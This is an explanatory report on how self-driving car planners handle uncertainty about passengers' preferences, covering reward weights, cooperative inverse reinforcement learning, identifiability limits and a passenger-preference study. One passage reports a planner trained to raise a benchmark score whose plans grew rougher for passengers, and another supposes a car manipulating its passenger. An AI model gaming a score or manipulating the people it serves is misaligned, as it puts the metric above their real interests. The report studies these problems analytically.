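# How self-driving cars should act when they are unsure what people want

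## Two kinds of uncertainty in a self-driving car

The software that steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car always works with incomplete information. It may lack facts about the road, such as whether a van ahead is parked or about to pull out, or whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step off. This is called environment uncertainty. Preference uncertainty is not knowing how the people the car serves rank the possible outcomes, even when the outcomes themselves are fully known. For example, the cameras may show clearly that the road is empty while the software has no information on whether the passenger would rather arrive three minutes sooner or read in peace on the way.

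In economics, a principal is a person or organization that someone else acts for. A self-driving car has several principals: the passenger, the owner, the company that operates it, the manufacturer and the public authorities that allow it on the road. They can disagree, but even a car that served only one passenger would be uncertain about what that passenger wants.

### How a planner chooses a trajectory

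The planner is the software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe a simple planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It formed the core of the winning entry in that year's nuPlan challenge, a competition built on recorded traffic. The planner finds the centre of the lane and assumes that everyone else on the road will keep their present speed. It then generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three paths, one along the centre line and one a metre to either side. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, scores the results and picks the highest. If even the best one would hit something within two seconds, the car brakes hard. Dauner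 and colleagues first tried using a single target speed, but any value led to either aggressive driving or too little progress in some scenarios.

The score is where the value judgements sit. *PlanWAM* (2026), a paper on a learned driving system, writes out the formula of one common benchmark:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

Each abbreviation stands for a feature, a measured property of the trajectory. NC measures whether the car causes a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. These two multiply the rest of the formula, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. TTC measures whether a collision is imminent, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures whether acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfort limits. The numbers 5, 5 and 2 are the reward weights, and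 the whole formula is a reward function. The simplest reward function is a weighted sum, $R = w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the features and $w$ for the weights. Specialists in motion planning and control reverse the sign and call it a cost, while utility theorists call it utility (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*).

Changing the weights in a driving score can change which trajectory scores higher on the same road. Suppose two trajectories are equally safe, but the brisk one makes full progress and fails the comfort check, while the gentle one makes 60% of the progress and passes. With weights of 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 for comfort, both score 10/12. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driving model Qwen-Drive was trained with weights of 6, 4 and 2 instead. Under those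 weights, the brisk trajectory scores 10 and the gentle one 9.6.

Somebody chose those numbers, and they apply to every passenger. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as unknown instead. Its simulated motorway planner has three weights, for speed, motion sickness and smooth acceleration, which add up to one and differ between passengers. The software starts with each weight at one third and keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, which it updates as evidence comes in. Collision risk has its own fixed weight, which learning about a passenger cannot change. A passenger's preferences can still affect safety, because one who cares only about speed pulls the car towards tighter gaps. With one such simulated passenger, the minimum predicted time to collision averaged 1.55 seconds, the lowest of the nine cases in the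 study.

### The slow lorry

For example, a car might be stuck behind a slow lorry and have to choose whether to overtake. Its software estimates a 0.7 probability that the passenger is in a hurry and a 0.3 probability that the passenger wants a calm ride.

| | In a hurry (0.7) | Wants a calm ride (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | +10 | −20 |
| Stay behind the lorry | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the opposite lane is clear, the software can predict the whole manoeuvre, and overtaking saves three minutes but adds four units of rough motion. A hurried passenger who values a minute at 6 and minds a unit of roughness at 2 gets 18 − 8 = 10. A passenger who values a minute at 4 and minds a unit of roughness at 8 gets 12 − 32 = −20. The features are the same for both passengers and only the weights differ. "Unknown weights" means that the car knows the features but not its passenger's weights. What it should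 do then depends on which of several rival rules it uses for choosing under uncertainty.

### The same arithmetic

The usual formal model for acting on imperfect information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the driving version set out by *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), the environment has a true state, the agent receives observations that depend on that state only through probabilities, and a given reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. Sunberg (2018), in *Efficiency and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles Through Planning With Uncertainty*, uses the same framework in search of cars that are assertive when they can be and careful when they must be. Stripped down to one decision, the value of an action $a$ is

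$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,R(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the hidden state of the world. The reward function $R$ is an input that nobody doubts.

For preference uncertainty the hidden quantity moves inside the reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot who both see the state of the world and both earn the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, for instance a set of weights, that only the human knows. The robot's one-step calculation becomes

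$$V(a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta)$$

This sum differs from the previous one only in the variable it runs over. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game has an equivalent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the hidden states of this POMDP as pairs of a world state and a reward parameter. With a thousand possible traffic situations and two possible passengers, there are two thousand hidden states, and the planner doesn't need to track which part of each one describes the road.

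Suppose, in the lorry example, that the passenger is certainly in a hurry but a bend hides the road ahead. With probability 0.7 the lane is free and overtaking is worth +10. With probability 0.3 an oncoming car forces the driver software to abandon the attempt and brake hard, which is worth −20. The probabilities and values all match those in the earlier table, so a planner that maximises expected value must make the same choice in both cases.

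When a trajectory's score is a weighted sum, its expected score under uncertain weights equals its score under the average weights, so Mo and colleagues can give their planner just the mean of the distribution. This discards the spread of the distribution. A passenger known to be lukewarm about speed gets the same drive as one who might either love it or hate it, if the average weights are the same.

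### Where the two come apart

The equivalence assumes that the probabilities and the scores are already on the table. With preferences, getting them there is most of the difficulty.

No sensor can measure what a passenger prefers. Cameras and laser scanners make mistakes about pedestrians, but better scanners make fewer, and engineers can check a prediction a second later by seeing whether the pedestrian stepped out. They have to infer the weights in a passenger's reward function from behaviour, such as what the passenger says, how they drive when they have the wheel, and whether they grab the handle above the door. That inference requires a theory of how preferences produce behaviour, and the theory can be wrong. Mo and colleagues propose to read passengers' emotions with in-cabin monitoring, but they still have to assume that a passenger prefers whichever trip had the higher average emotion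 score, and in their simulations a formula generates the emotions.

Even a correct theory would leave gaps, which Amin and Singh (2016) sort by cause in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. First, no behaviour can rule out that a person is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent person might do anything. Second, behaviour doesn't reveal the units of a reward function. Third, the same behaviour can be the best choice under several quite different reward functions. Amin and Singh prove that a learner can close this third gap by watching the person in only a few environments, provided it can choose them. A car can't choose them, because it is limited to the roads on its route, such as the way to the office. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited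 data as the set of all reward functions that a learning method could settle on.

Hard acceleration brings on motion sickness, so the two features rise and fall together. One of the passengers Mo and colleagues simulated, "Zoey", likes speed, hates being sick and has no feelings about acceleration itself. In the version of Zoey most prone to sickness, their method mistakenly put a weight of 0.331 on acceleration and only 0.059 on sickness. That mistake may make little difference on most trips, but it matters on trips where acceleration and sickness don't go together, which are the trips on which the car has the least evidence. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the related point that people reveal preferences only in choices they face, and they rarely face emergencies.

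Nothing fixes the scales of the rival reward functions either. Amin and Singh prove that a reward function $R$ and the function $\alpha R + c$, for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$, lead to identical behaviour in every environment. If we divide the calm passenger's column in the lorry table by ten, the loss from overtaking falls from 20 to 2. This passenger would still stay behind the lorry and make every other choice as before, but an expected-value planner would now weigh a possible loss of 2, instead of 20, against the possible gain of 10. Boutilier (2003) concludes more generally that decisions that average over possible utility functions are sensitive to how each function happens to be written. This problem doesn't arise at the hidden bend, because a single reward function scores both the free lane and the oncoming car.

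One can fix the units by convention. Mo and colleagues make the weights add up to one. Amin and Singh, who want to identify a single reward function rather than average several, rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling the lorry table this way would make the hurried passenger's delay as bad as the calm passenger's fright, whereas the table makes the fright twice as bad. Knox and colleagues suggest money as the unit for driving rewards. This seems more promising because people trade money against time and comfort, although ten dollars means more to some passengers than to others. The +10 and −20 in the table therefore already depend on a judgement that could not have come from watching the passenger's ordinary choices.

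Mistakes about what a passenger wants are also harder to detect than mistakes about traffic. Misjudging a gap in traffic leads to hard braking, a near miss or a crash, which the car's logs record, whereas misjudging a passenger usually leads to an uneventful trip that the passenger disliked. The scores that researchers use to develop planners barely measure this dislike. Zhu and colleagues found that the comfort check failed in only 0.14% of the evaluations they ran, and a check that nearly everything passes cannot distinguish a pleasant ride from a tiresome one. When developers trained the planner ReCogDrive-2B to raise its score, the score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but the average peak acceleration in its plans also rose, from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared. The simulated controls smoothed out much of that increase, but the executed forward-and-back peak still rose from 0.88 to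 1.20, so the passenger would have had a somewhat rougher ride despite the higher score. In 2021, Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none. Passengers can complain, but one who sat behind a lorry for ten minutes may never learn that the software had evaluated a plan to overtake it.

However, the passenger knows what they want and is in the car, so they can answer a question, object, press a button or, in some cars, take over. The car has no one to ask about what lies behind a bend. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as a second player who has a reason to teach, and they illustrate this with a toy problem about office supplies. A person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, and may make two items while a robot watches. The robot will then make either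 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person were alone, they should make two staples. With the robot watching, they should make one of each. That is worth 0.02 less to the person, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

A passenger might similarly protest loudly at the first firm braking to set the tone for the journey. Software that took the protest literally would overestimate the passenger's displeasure. Having a partner also makes the planning problem bigger. In the POMDP version, the planner must consider every way of assigning a human action to each possible reward parameter. Even three actions and ten candidate parameters give 59,049 combinations.

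### Other drivers' motives

Other drivers have preferences too, and a self-driving car can infer them with the same mathematics. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) models a human driver as roughly maximising a weighted sum of features, such as distance from lane edges and other cars, and learns the weights from demonstrations or stated preferences. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues) treats the probability of an action as rising exponentially with its reward to the driver. Mo and colleagues use the same exponential form for a passenger's choice between two trips. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies Bayesian updating to 219 recorded encounters at roundabouts in the United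 States and Germany to estimate how each driver weighed their own progress, courtesy to the other car and confidence about what it would do.

These cases are better classed as environment uncertainty, even though they all involve uncertainty about someone's reward weights. In Sadigh's framework, the self-driving car maximises its own reward function and uses the human driver's reward function only to predict what that driver will do. If the car learns that the driver in the next lane is impatient, it can predict that the driver will probably close the gap, but what counts as a good trip stays the same. Learning that the passenger is impatient does change what counts as a good trip, and may not affect the car's predictions at all. In the notation above, the other driver's weights help to predict the next state $s$, while the passenger's weights are the $\theta$ inside $R$.

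The car may therefore use what it learns about other drivers' wishes in ways that it may not use what it learns about its passenger's. *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that probes other drivers, for example by inching forward at a junction to see whether they give way. It can also use what a driver wants to get that driver to change lanes or go first. A car that used its passenger's wishes to influence the passenger in this way, for example to get them to accept a cheaper route, would have stopped working for the passenger.

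Whether a fact about a person belongs to the environment or to the standard for the car's behavior depends on the role the fact plays, not on whom it describes. Wang and colleagues add a courtesy term to the self-driving car's reward, which lowers the reward as the car disturbs what the other driver would otherwise have done. To that extent, the designers make the other driver's plans part of the standard. Some facts about the passenger, meanwhile, belong to the environment. Mo and colleagues separate susceptibility to motion sickness, which predicts how ill a given ride will make someone, from the weight that represents how much the person minds. Learning a desire also doesn't mean adopting it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that sees that a person wants coffee in the morning should fetch the coffee, not start to want some itself.

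### Preferences, instructions and interests

Suppose a passenger who gets carsick says "go faster". Gabriel distinguishes several things that an artificial agent might try to follow, including instructions, preferences and interests. The instruction is what the passenger said, the preference is how the passenger ranks the ways the trip could go, and the interest is what is good for the passenger. Each may require the car to drive differently, but the passenger's words alone are not enough to determine whether they do.

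The passenger may know about the nausea and accept it to reach an appointment on time. The instruction then matches the passenger's preference, though it may still conflict with their interests. "Alice", another of the simulated passengers of Mo and colleagues, is built this way, with approval that depends only on speed. In the version of Alice most prone to sickness, learning moved 97% of the weight to speed. Her average speed rose from 17.9 to 19.8 metres per second and her approval rose with it, while her average sickness doubled from 0.55 to 1.14 on a scale where 10 is vomiting. The method worked as designed and still made her sicker, although the sickness was simulated and mild, barely past the point where symptoms become noticeable.

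Or perhaps the passenger has forgotten that fast bends make them queasy. The instruction then conflicts with their own ranking of the trips, and a car that follows it exactly gives them a ride they would not have picked. Gabriel's category of informed preferences, what someone would want if rational and well informed, covers this case. But to use it, the software has to correct what it observes, and the data alone cannot justify the correction. Acting directly on the passenger's interests avoids helping people to harm themselves, but it lets somebody else's idea of well-being overrule an adult who would rather be early and queasy.

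*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to making preferences the target of alignment. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. When a car is deciding whether to overtake, the passenger's preference will often be the best evidence available. The objection has more force when the passenger prefers one trip to another because of a false belief about how it will feel, which the car cannot detect from the request "go faster" alone.

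## Learning from how a person drives

Many passengers also drive, and a car that records them at the wheel collects hours of evidence about how they trade time against comfort. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that take such a record and search for a reward function under which the person's driving would have scored well. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function.

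Learning from how a person drives is appealing because people can usually drive better than they can explain their driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver balances on a motorway, including following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and how often to change lanes. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify how much weight to give each one. In practice, engineers often adjust a reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng proposed demonstrating the driving instead, as one does with a learner.

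### From recorded drives to weights

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a standard version of the method. For each recorded drive, or trajectory $\tau$, the software adds up the features along the way to get a short list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. It then averages these lists over all the recorded drives to get $\bar\phi$.

Many different weights, including all zeros, would make the same drives look good. Ziebart and colleagues address this by assigning a probability to each possible trajectory. They require the predicted average of every feature to equal the recorded average. Many probability distributions meet that requirement, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the recorded averages don't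 support.

The mathematics is a standard constrained maximisation. The quantity to maximise is the entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, subject to the probabilities adding up to one and to $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \bar\phi$. Each constraint gets a multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $\log P(\tau) = w\cdot\phi(\tau) + \text{constant}$, where $w$ collects the multipliers for the features. Therefore

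$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\tau')}$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. This distribution is also a noisy-rational choice model, in which people usually pick the better option but err more often when the options have similar rewards.

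It remains to find $w$. The software looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable, and the slope of the log probability turns out to be very simple:

$$\nabla L(w) = \bar\phi - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\,\phi(\tau)$$

This is the recorded average minus the predicted average. If the person drove more smoothly than the current weights predict, the software makes the weight on roughness more negative and predicts again, repeating until the two averages match. As long as the driver's actions have predictable effects, the search cannot get stuck on weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. A road network contains too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end of the trip to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver would use each stretch of road.

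Abbeel and Ng showed why matching averages is enough for many purposes. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, then two ways of driving with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. A car can therefore drive as well as the person by the person's own standard without knowing that standard. The guarantee covers roads like the ones in the record, and it depends on the list of features. If someone avoids a street because a school is on it, but the list has no feature for schools, the software will attribute the detour to something else.

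### Ten drives behind a lorry

Suppose a person has driven the same road ten times and met a slow lorry every time. There were three things to do.

| | Minutes saved | Units of roughness | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait for a long gap, then overtake | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Overtake at once | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The recorded averages are 1.8 minutes saved and 1.4 units of roughness. With both weights at zero, the three options are equally probable and the predicted averages are both 1.67. The person saved more time than that and accepted less roughness. If the software moves each weight by half the gap between the recorded and predicted averages, the weight on time becomes 0.07 and the weight on roughness −0.13. The predicted roughness falls to 1.42, close to the recorded 1.4, but overtaking at once becomes less probable and the predicted time saved drops to 1.53. The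 next step therefore raises the weight on time to 0.20. The weights settle at 0.88 for a minute saved and −0.66 for a unit of roughness, so this person will accept one and a third units of roughness to save a minute.

The predictions also match how often the person chose each option, because there are only three options and two weights. On a real road, with thousands of possible trajectories, they would match only the averages.

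The method fails if the person is too consistent. If they had waited for the long gap all ten times, larger weights would always have fitted the record better than smaller ones, and the search would never have stopped.

### Keeping a posterior

The procedure so far returns one set of weights however thin the evidence is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour typically contains too little information to single out one reward function, and they kept a probability for every candidate. The software starts with prior probabilities $P(w)$ and multiplies them by the probability of the recorded drives under each candidate:

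$$P(w \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\,\alpha\, w\cdot\phi(\tau_i)}}{Z(\alpha w)}$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably the driver picks the better option. Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential to each action rather than to the whole trajectory, and they score an action by the highest total reward the driver can still get after taking it. When a drive involves only one choice, the two versions give the same result.

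The two passengers from the earlier lorry example can serve as the candidates. The hurried one values a minute at 6 and minds a unit of roughness at 2, while for the calm one the figures are 4 and 8. Before any driving, the software gives the hurried type a probability of 0.7. With $\alpha$ set to 0.1, one recorded drive has these effects:

| | Stay behind | Wait, then overtake | Overtake at once |
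|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if hurried | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Probability if calm | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Posterior for "hurried" after this drive | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Calm and hurried drivers are about equally likely to wait for a long gap, so seeing a driver wait barely changes the probability of either type. Overtaking at once is strong evidence that the driver is hurried, because a calm driver would hardly ever do it. After all ten drives, the posterior probability that the driver is hurried is 0.86.

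These figures depend heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, a single drive behind the lorry would cut the probability of "hurried" from 0.7 to about one in ten thousand, so one unusually relaxed drive could settle the question. The figures also depend on which types of driver the prior includes. In the weights that best fitted the ten drives, a minute is worth 1.33 units of roughness, compared with 3 for the hurried type and 0.5 for the calm type. The real driver therefore lies between the two types, and the software can't identify a driver the prior leaves out, however many drives it observes.

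Nobody can write down the full posterior for realistic problems, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by a random walk through the space of reward functions. On randomly generated decision problems with up to 1,000 states, their estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which returns a single answer. They also proved that the best policy for the posterior's average reward function has the lowest expected loss. The same shortcut lets Mo and colleagues give their planner only the mean weights.

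### From taxi routes to trained planners

Abbeel and Ng tried their version on a simulated motorway. The car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could only choose a lane or drive off the road on either side. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the main aim was to avoid collisions, and in the "nasty" style it was to hit as many cars as possible. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and then picked a policy by inspection. The chosen policy reproduced the style every time.

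The recovered weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. A third driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any in the way. The collision weight for this driver was +0.009, which wrongly implies a slight preference for colliding. The learned policy collided about as often as the demonstrator had, so the imitation succeeded despite the wrong weight. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance, not the weights.

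Ziebart and colleagues used real driving data, but to study routes rather than manoeuvres. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The most probable route under these weights, given the start and destination, shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%.

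A model that applied the exponential at each turn, in the manner of Ramachandran and Amir, reached 77.3%. Ziebart and colleagues attribute its weakness to how it divides probability among routes. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first stretch, a turn-by-turn model gives the separate route half the probability and the other two a quarter each. The whole-trajectory model gives each route a third.

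The taxi study learned one set of weights for 25 people, and a person's routes reveal much less detail about how they drive than their braking habits do. *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the individual user's driving style.

Of the 2026 systems described earlier, ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive were trained to raise a score whose weights engineers had fixed in advance. Mo and colleagues keep a distribution over a passenger's weights, but they update it from how the passenger responds to trips, not from how the passenger drives. Some other systems train a network to copy an individual driver without using a reward function.

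Copying a driver's actions avoids the ambiguities discussed below because it doesn't require inferring what the driver wants. But it also doesn't produce a compact description of those wants that a planner can use on a new road. In an abstract grid test, Abbeel and Ng's method needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's moves. However, that program acted at random wherever it had not seen the expert, so the result is only weak evidence about a modern network trained on a great deal of driving.

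### Reward functions that driving cannot tell apart

Behaviour does not reveal the scale of a reward function, as the lorry table showed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this harmless in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because rescaling does not change the order of preferences. They are right about a planner that uses one reward function, but not about one that averages over the reward functions of several possible passengers.

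The exponential model does yield a definite scale, but that scale measures how consistent the driver is. Doubling both weights in the ten-drive example would raise the predicted share of long-gap overtaking from 60% to 82%. So a second driver who waited for the long gap in 82% of drives, with the remainder split evenly, would get weights twice as large, even though both drivers trade minutes for roughness at exactly the same rate. Nothing in the record shows that the second driver cares twice as much, since they may just be less distractible.

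A less obvious ambiguity comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning program extra rewards along the way to speed up its training, and they wanted to know which extra rewards are safe. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, with zero for the state that ends the trip, and add to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

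$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the best whatever $\Phi$ is. They also proved a converse. Any change to the reward function other than this one and positive linear rescaling can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes something more about the environment.

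This is because the additions cancel along the way. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is 5 on a motorway and 0 everywhere else. A trip then gains 5 points on joining the motorway and loses 5 on leaving it, so every trip that starts and finishes on ordinary streets has the same total score as before. Someone who loves joining motorways and hates leaving them just as much will therefore drive exactly like someone who has no feelings about motorways, and nobody could tell the two apart from recordings of their best driving.

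Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the car uses the reward function it infers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give an exact test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the evidence is the same under two reward functions, the ambiguity between them is tolerable for a given use if that use also has the same result under both. For example, two reward functions that differ only by reward shaping have the same best policy in every environment, so the car can use either to choose the best route. But the car can't use them to tell the passenger "you enjoy joining motorways", because shaping can change the reward for joining one.

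Other ambiguities cause harm only away from the roads where people were recorded. Skalse and colleagues describe changes that shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, two drivers approach an amber light, and each has an even chance of getting through by speeding up. The first values getting through at +4 and having to brake hard at −2, so speeding up is worth 1 on average. The second values these outcomes at +10 and −8, which also averages 1. Slowing down is worth 3 to both, so both slow down, and watching them at this junction can't show which values each driver has. At a junction where the chance of getting through is 0.7, speeding up is worth 2.2 to the first driver and 4.6 to the second, so only the second speeds up. A car that had learned the wrong pair of values would make the wrong choice there. Recording people on a wider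 range of roads reduces this kind of ambiguity, but only as far as the roads they happen to use allow.

### Goals and mistakes

All of this assumes that the driver chooses well, or at least errs at random. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the decision procedure, including the person's skill, habits and biases, that turns $R$ into behaviour. (They call $p$ the "planner", but this report uses that word for the car's software.) The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

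Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is some decision procedure $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the procedure that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. More recordings don't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity is worse than the one Amin and Singh reduced by varying the environment, because their method works only if the person acts optimally.

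The car's regret, the gap between what its policy achieves and the best that was achievable, could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the car follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The usual response to results like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and find that this preference doesn't help. Consider a driver who always stays behind lorries. Perhaps the driver wants nothing and merely has a habit, or perhaps they value, at each moment, doing precisely what they do at that moment. Both explanations take hardly more code than a plain description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible. Any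 sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. Behaviour that fits a driver who likes calm and pursues it competently also fits one who hates calm and always picks the option that is worst by their own preferences.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a human would accept is more complex than the silly ones. They reason that an acceptable explanation has to state how strong each human bias is, and in whom, and that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple formula for this.

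Yet people read each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that a machine needs to have some built in. The exponential model is one. It makes better options more probable, which excludes the driver who always picks the worst, and this seems safe to assume for ordinary driving. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that inverse reinforcement learning must fail on the road, but it does mean that part of any answer comes from the engineer's idea of how people make decisions.

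The exponential model handles repeated mistakes less well because it treats errors as random, so that they average out over many drives. If someone brakes late every time because they misjudge distances, the error doesn't average out, and the software infers that they like braking late. Some researchers have estimated particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences, but this works only for biases someone has thought to include.

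Researchers also disagree about what causes the scatter in people's driving. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose what is best for them and only look erratic because an observer cannot see every feature they respond to. Under this assumption, the maximum entropy method is a special case, so the same formula can fit the same drives whether drivers make mistakes or the observer is missing features. The two explanations still call for different engineering. The car should not copy an odd lane change if it was a slip, but it should if the driver was avoiding a pothole that the software has no feature for.

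Evidence beyond a person's behaviour can sometimes help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because she wants the money and trusts her cards, or because she wants to lose to Bob and thinks, from his manner, that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which it was. A car cannot inspect its driver's reasoning, but it can find out whether drivers like their own driving when they experience it as passengers.

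### Do people want to be driven as they drive?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) ran that test in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Earlier researchers working on learning a user's style, including Kuderer and colleagues, had assumed that an aggressive driver wants an aggressive car. Basu and colleagues had 15 students each drive a 9.6-mile simulated course with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning left at a light. In a later session, the students sat as passengers while the simulator replayed some of the tasks in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive style.

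The students did not know that their own driving was among the four. In pilot runs, some people had recognised themselves by the jerky steering and mistimed braking caused by the simulator's controls, so the researchers smoothed the recordings. They also changed the scenery and shuffled the order of tasks. The students rated every ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would want it for everyday use. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score for each style from measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns.

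On average the students preferred a style more defensive than their own, and 9 of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. Most thought they preferred their own style. On each task, between 80% and 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they took for their own. But between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style on each task, and the defensiveness of the style they took for their own correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One student complained that a recording of their own lane change "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

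The 0.86 correlation has more than one possible explanation. Basu and colleagues take it to mean that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. It could also be that people think well of their own driving, and so assume that any ride they enjoyed resembles it. The study can't separate these explanations because the same people gave both ratings for the same rides. Either way, a car that learns from recordings of a person's driving has a poor guide to the ride that person will enjoy.

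The preference also changed with the task. Analysed separately, only two of the four test tasks showed a significant gap between the students' own style and the style they preferred: changing lanes around a slow car while another car approached fast in the next lane, and stopping at a light before turning left. When the car in front slowed down and forced a simpler lane change, the students had left so much room that they preferred, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. Making the car less aggressive than each driver's recorded style by a fixed amount would therefore have made that manoeuvre worse.

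Only fifteen students took part, and twelve of them were aged 18 to 24. The main test has 60 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis counted each student's several tasks as separate evidence, so the p-value of 0.012 probably makes the result look firmer than it is. The students could choose only among the four styles on offer, which may not have included the one they would have liked best. The simulator was a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals, and it didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking. Feeling it, as passengers in a real car do, could well push preferences further towards defensive driving.

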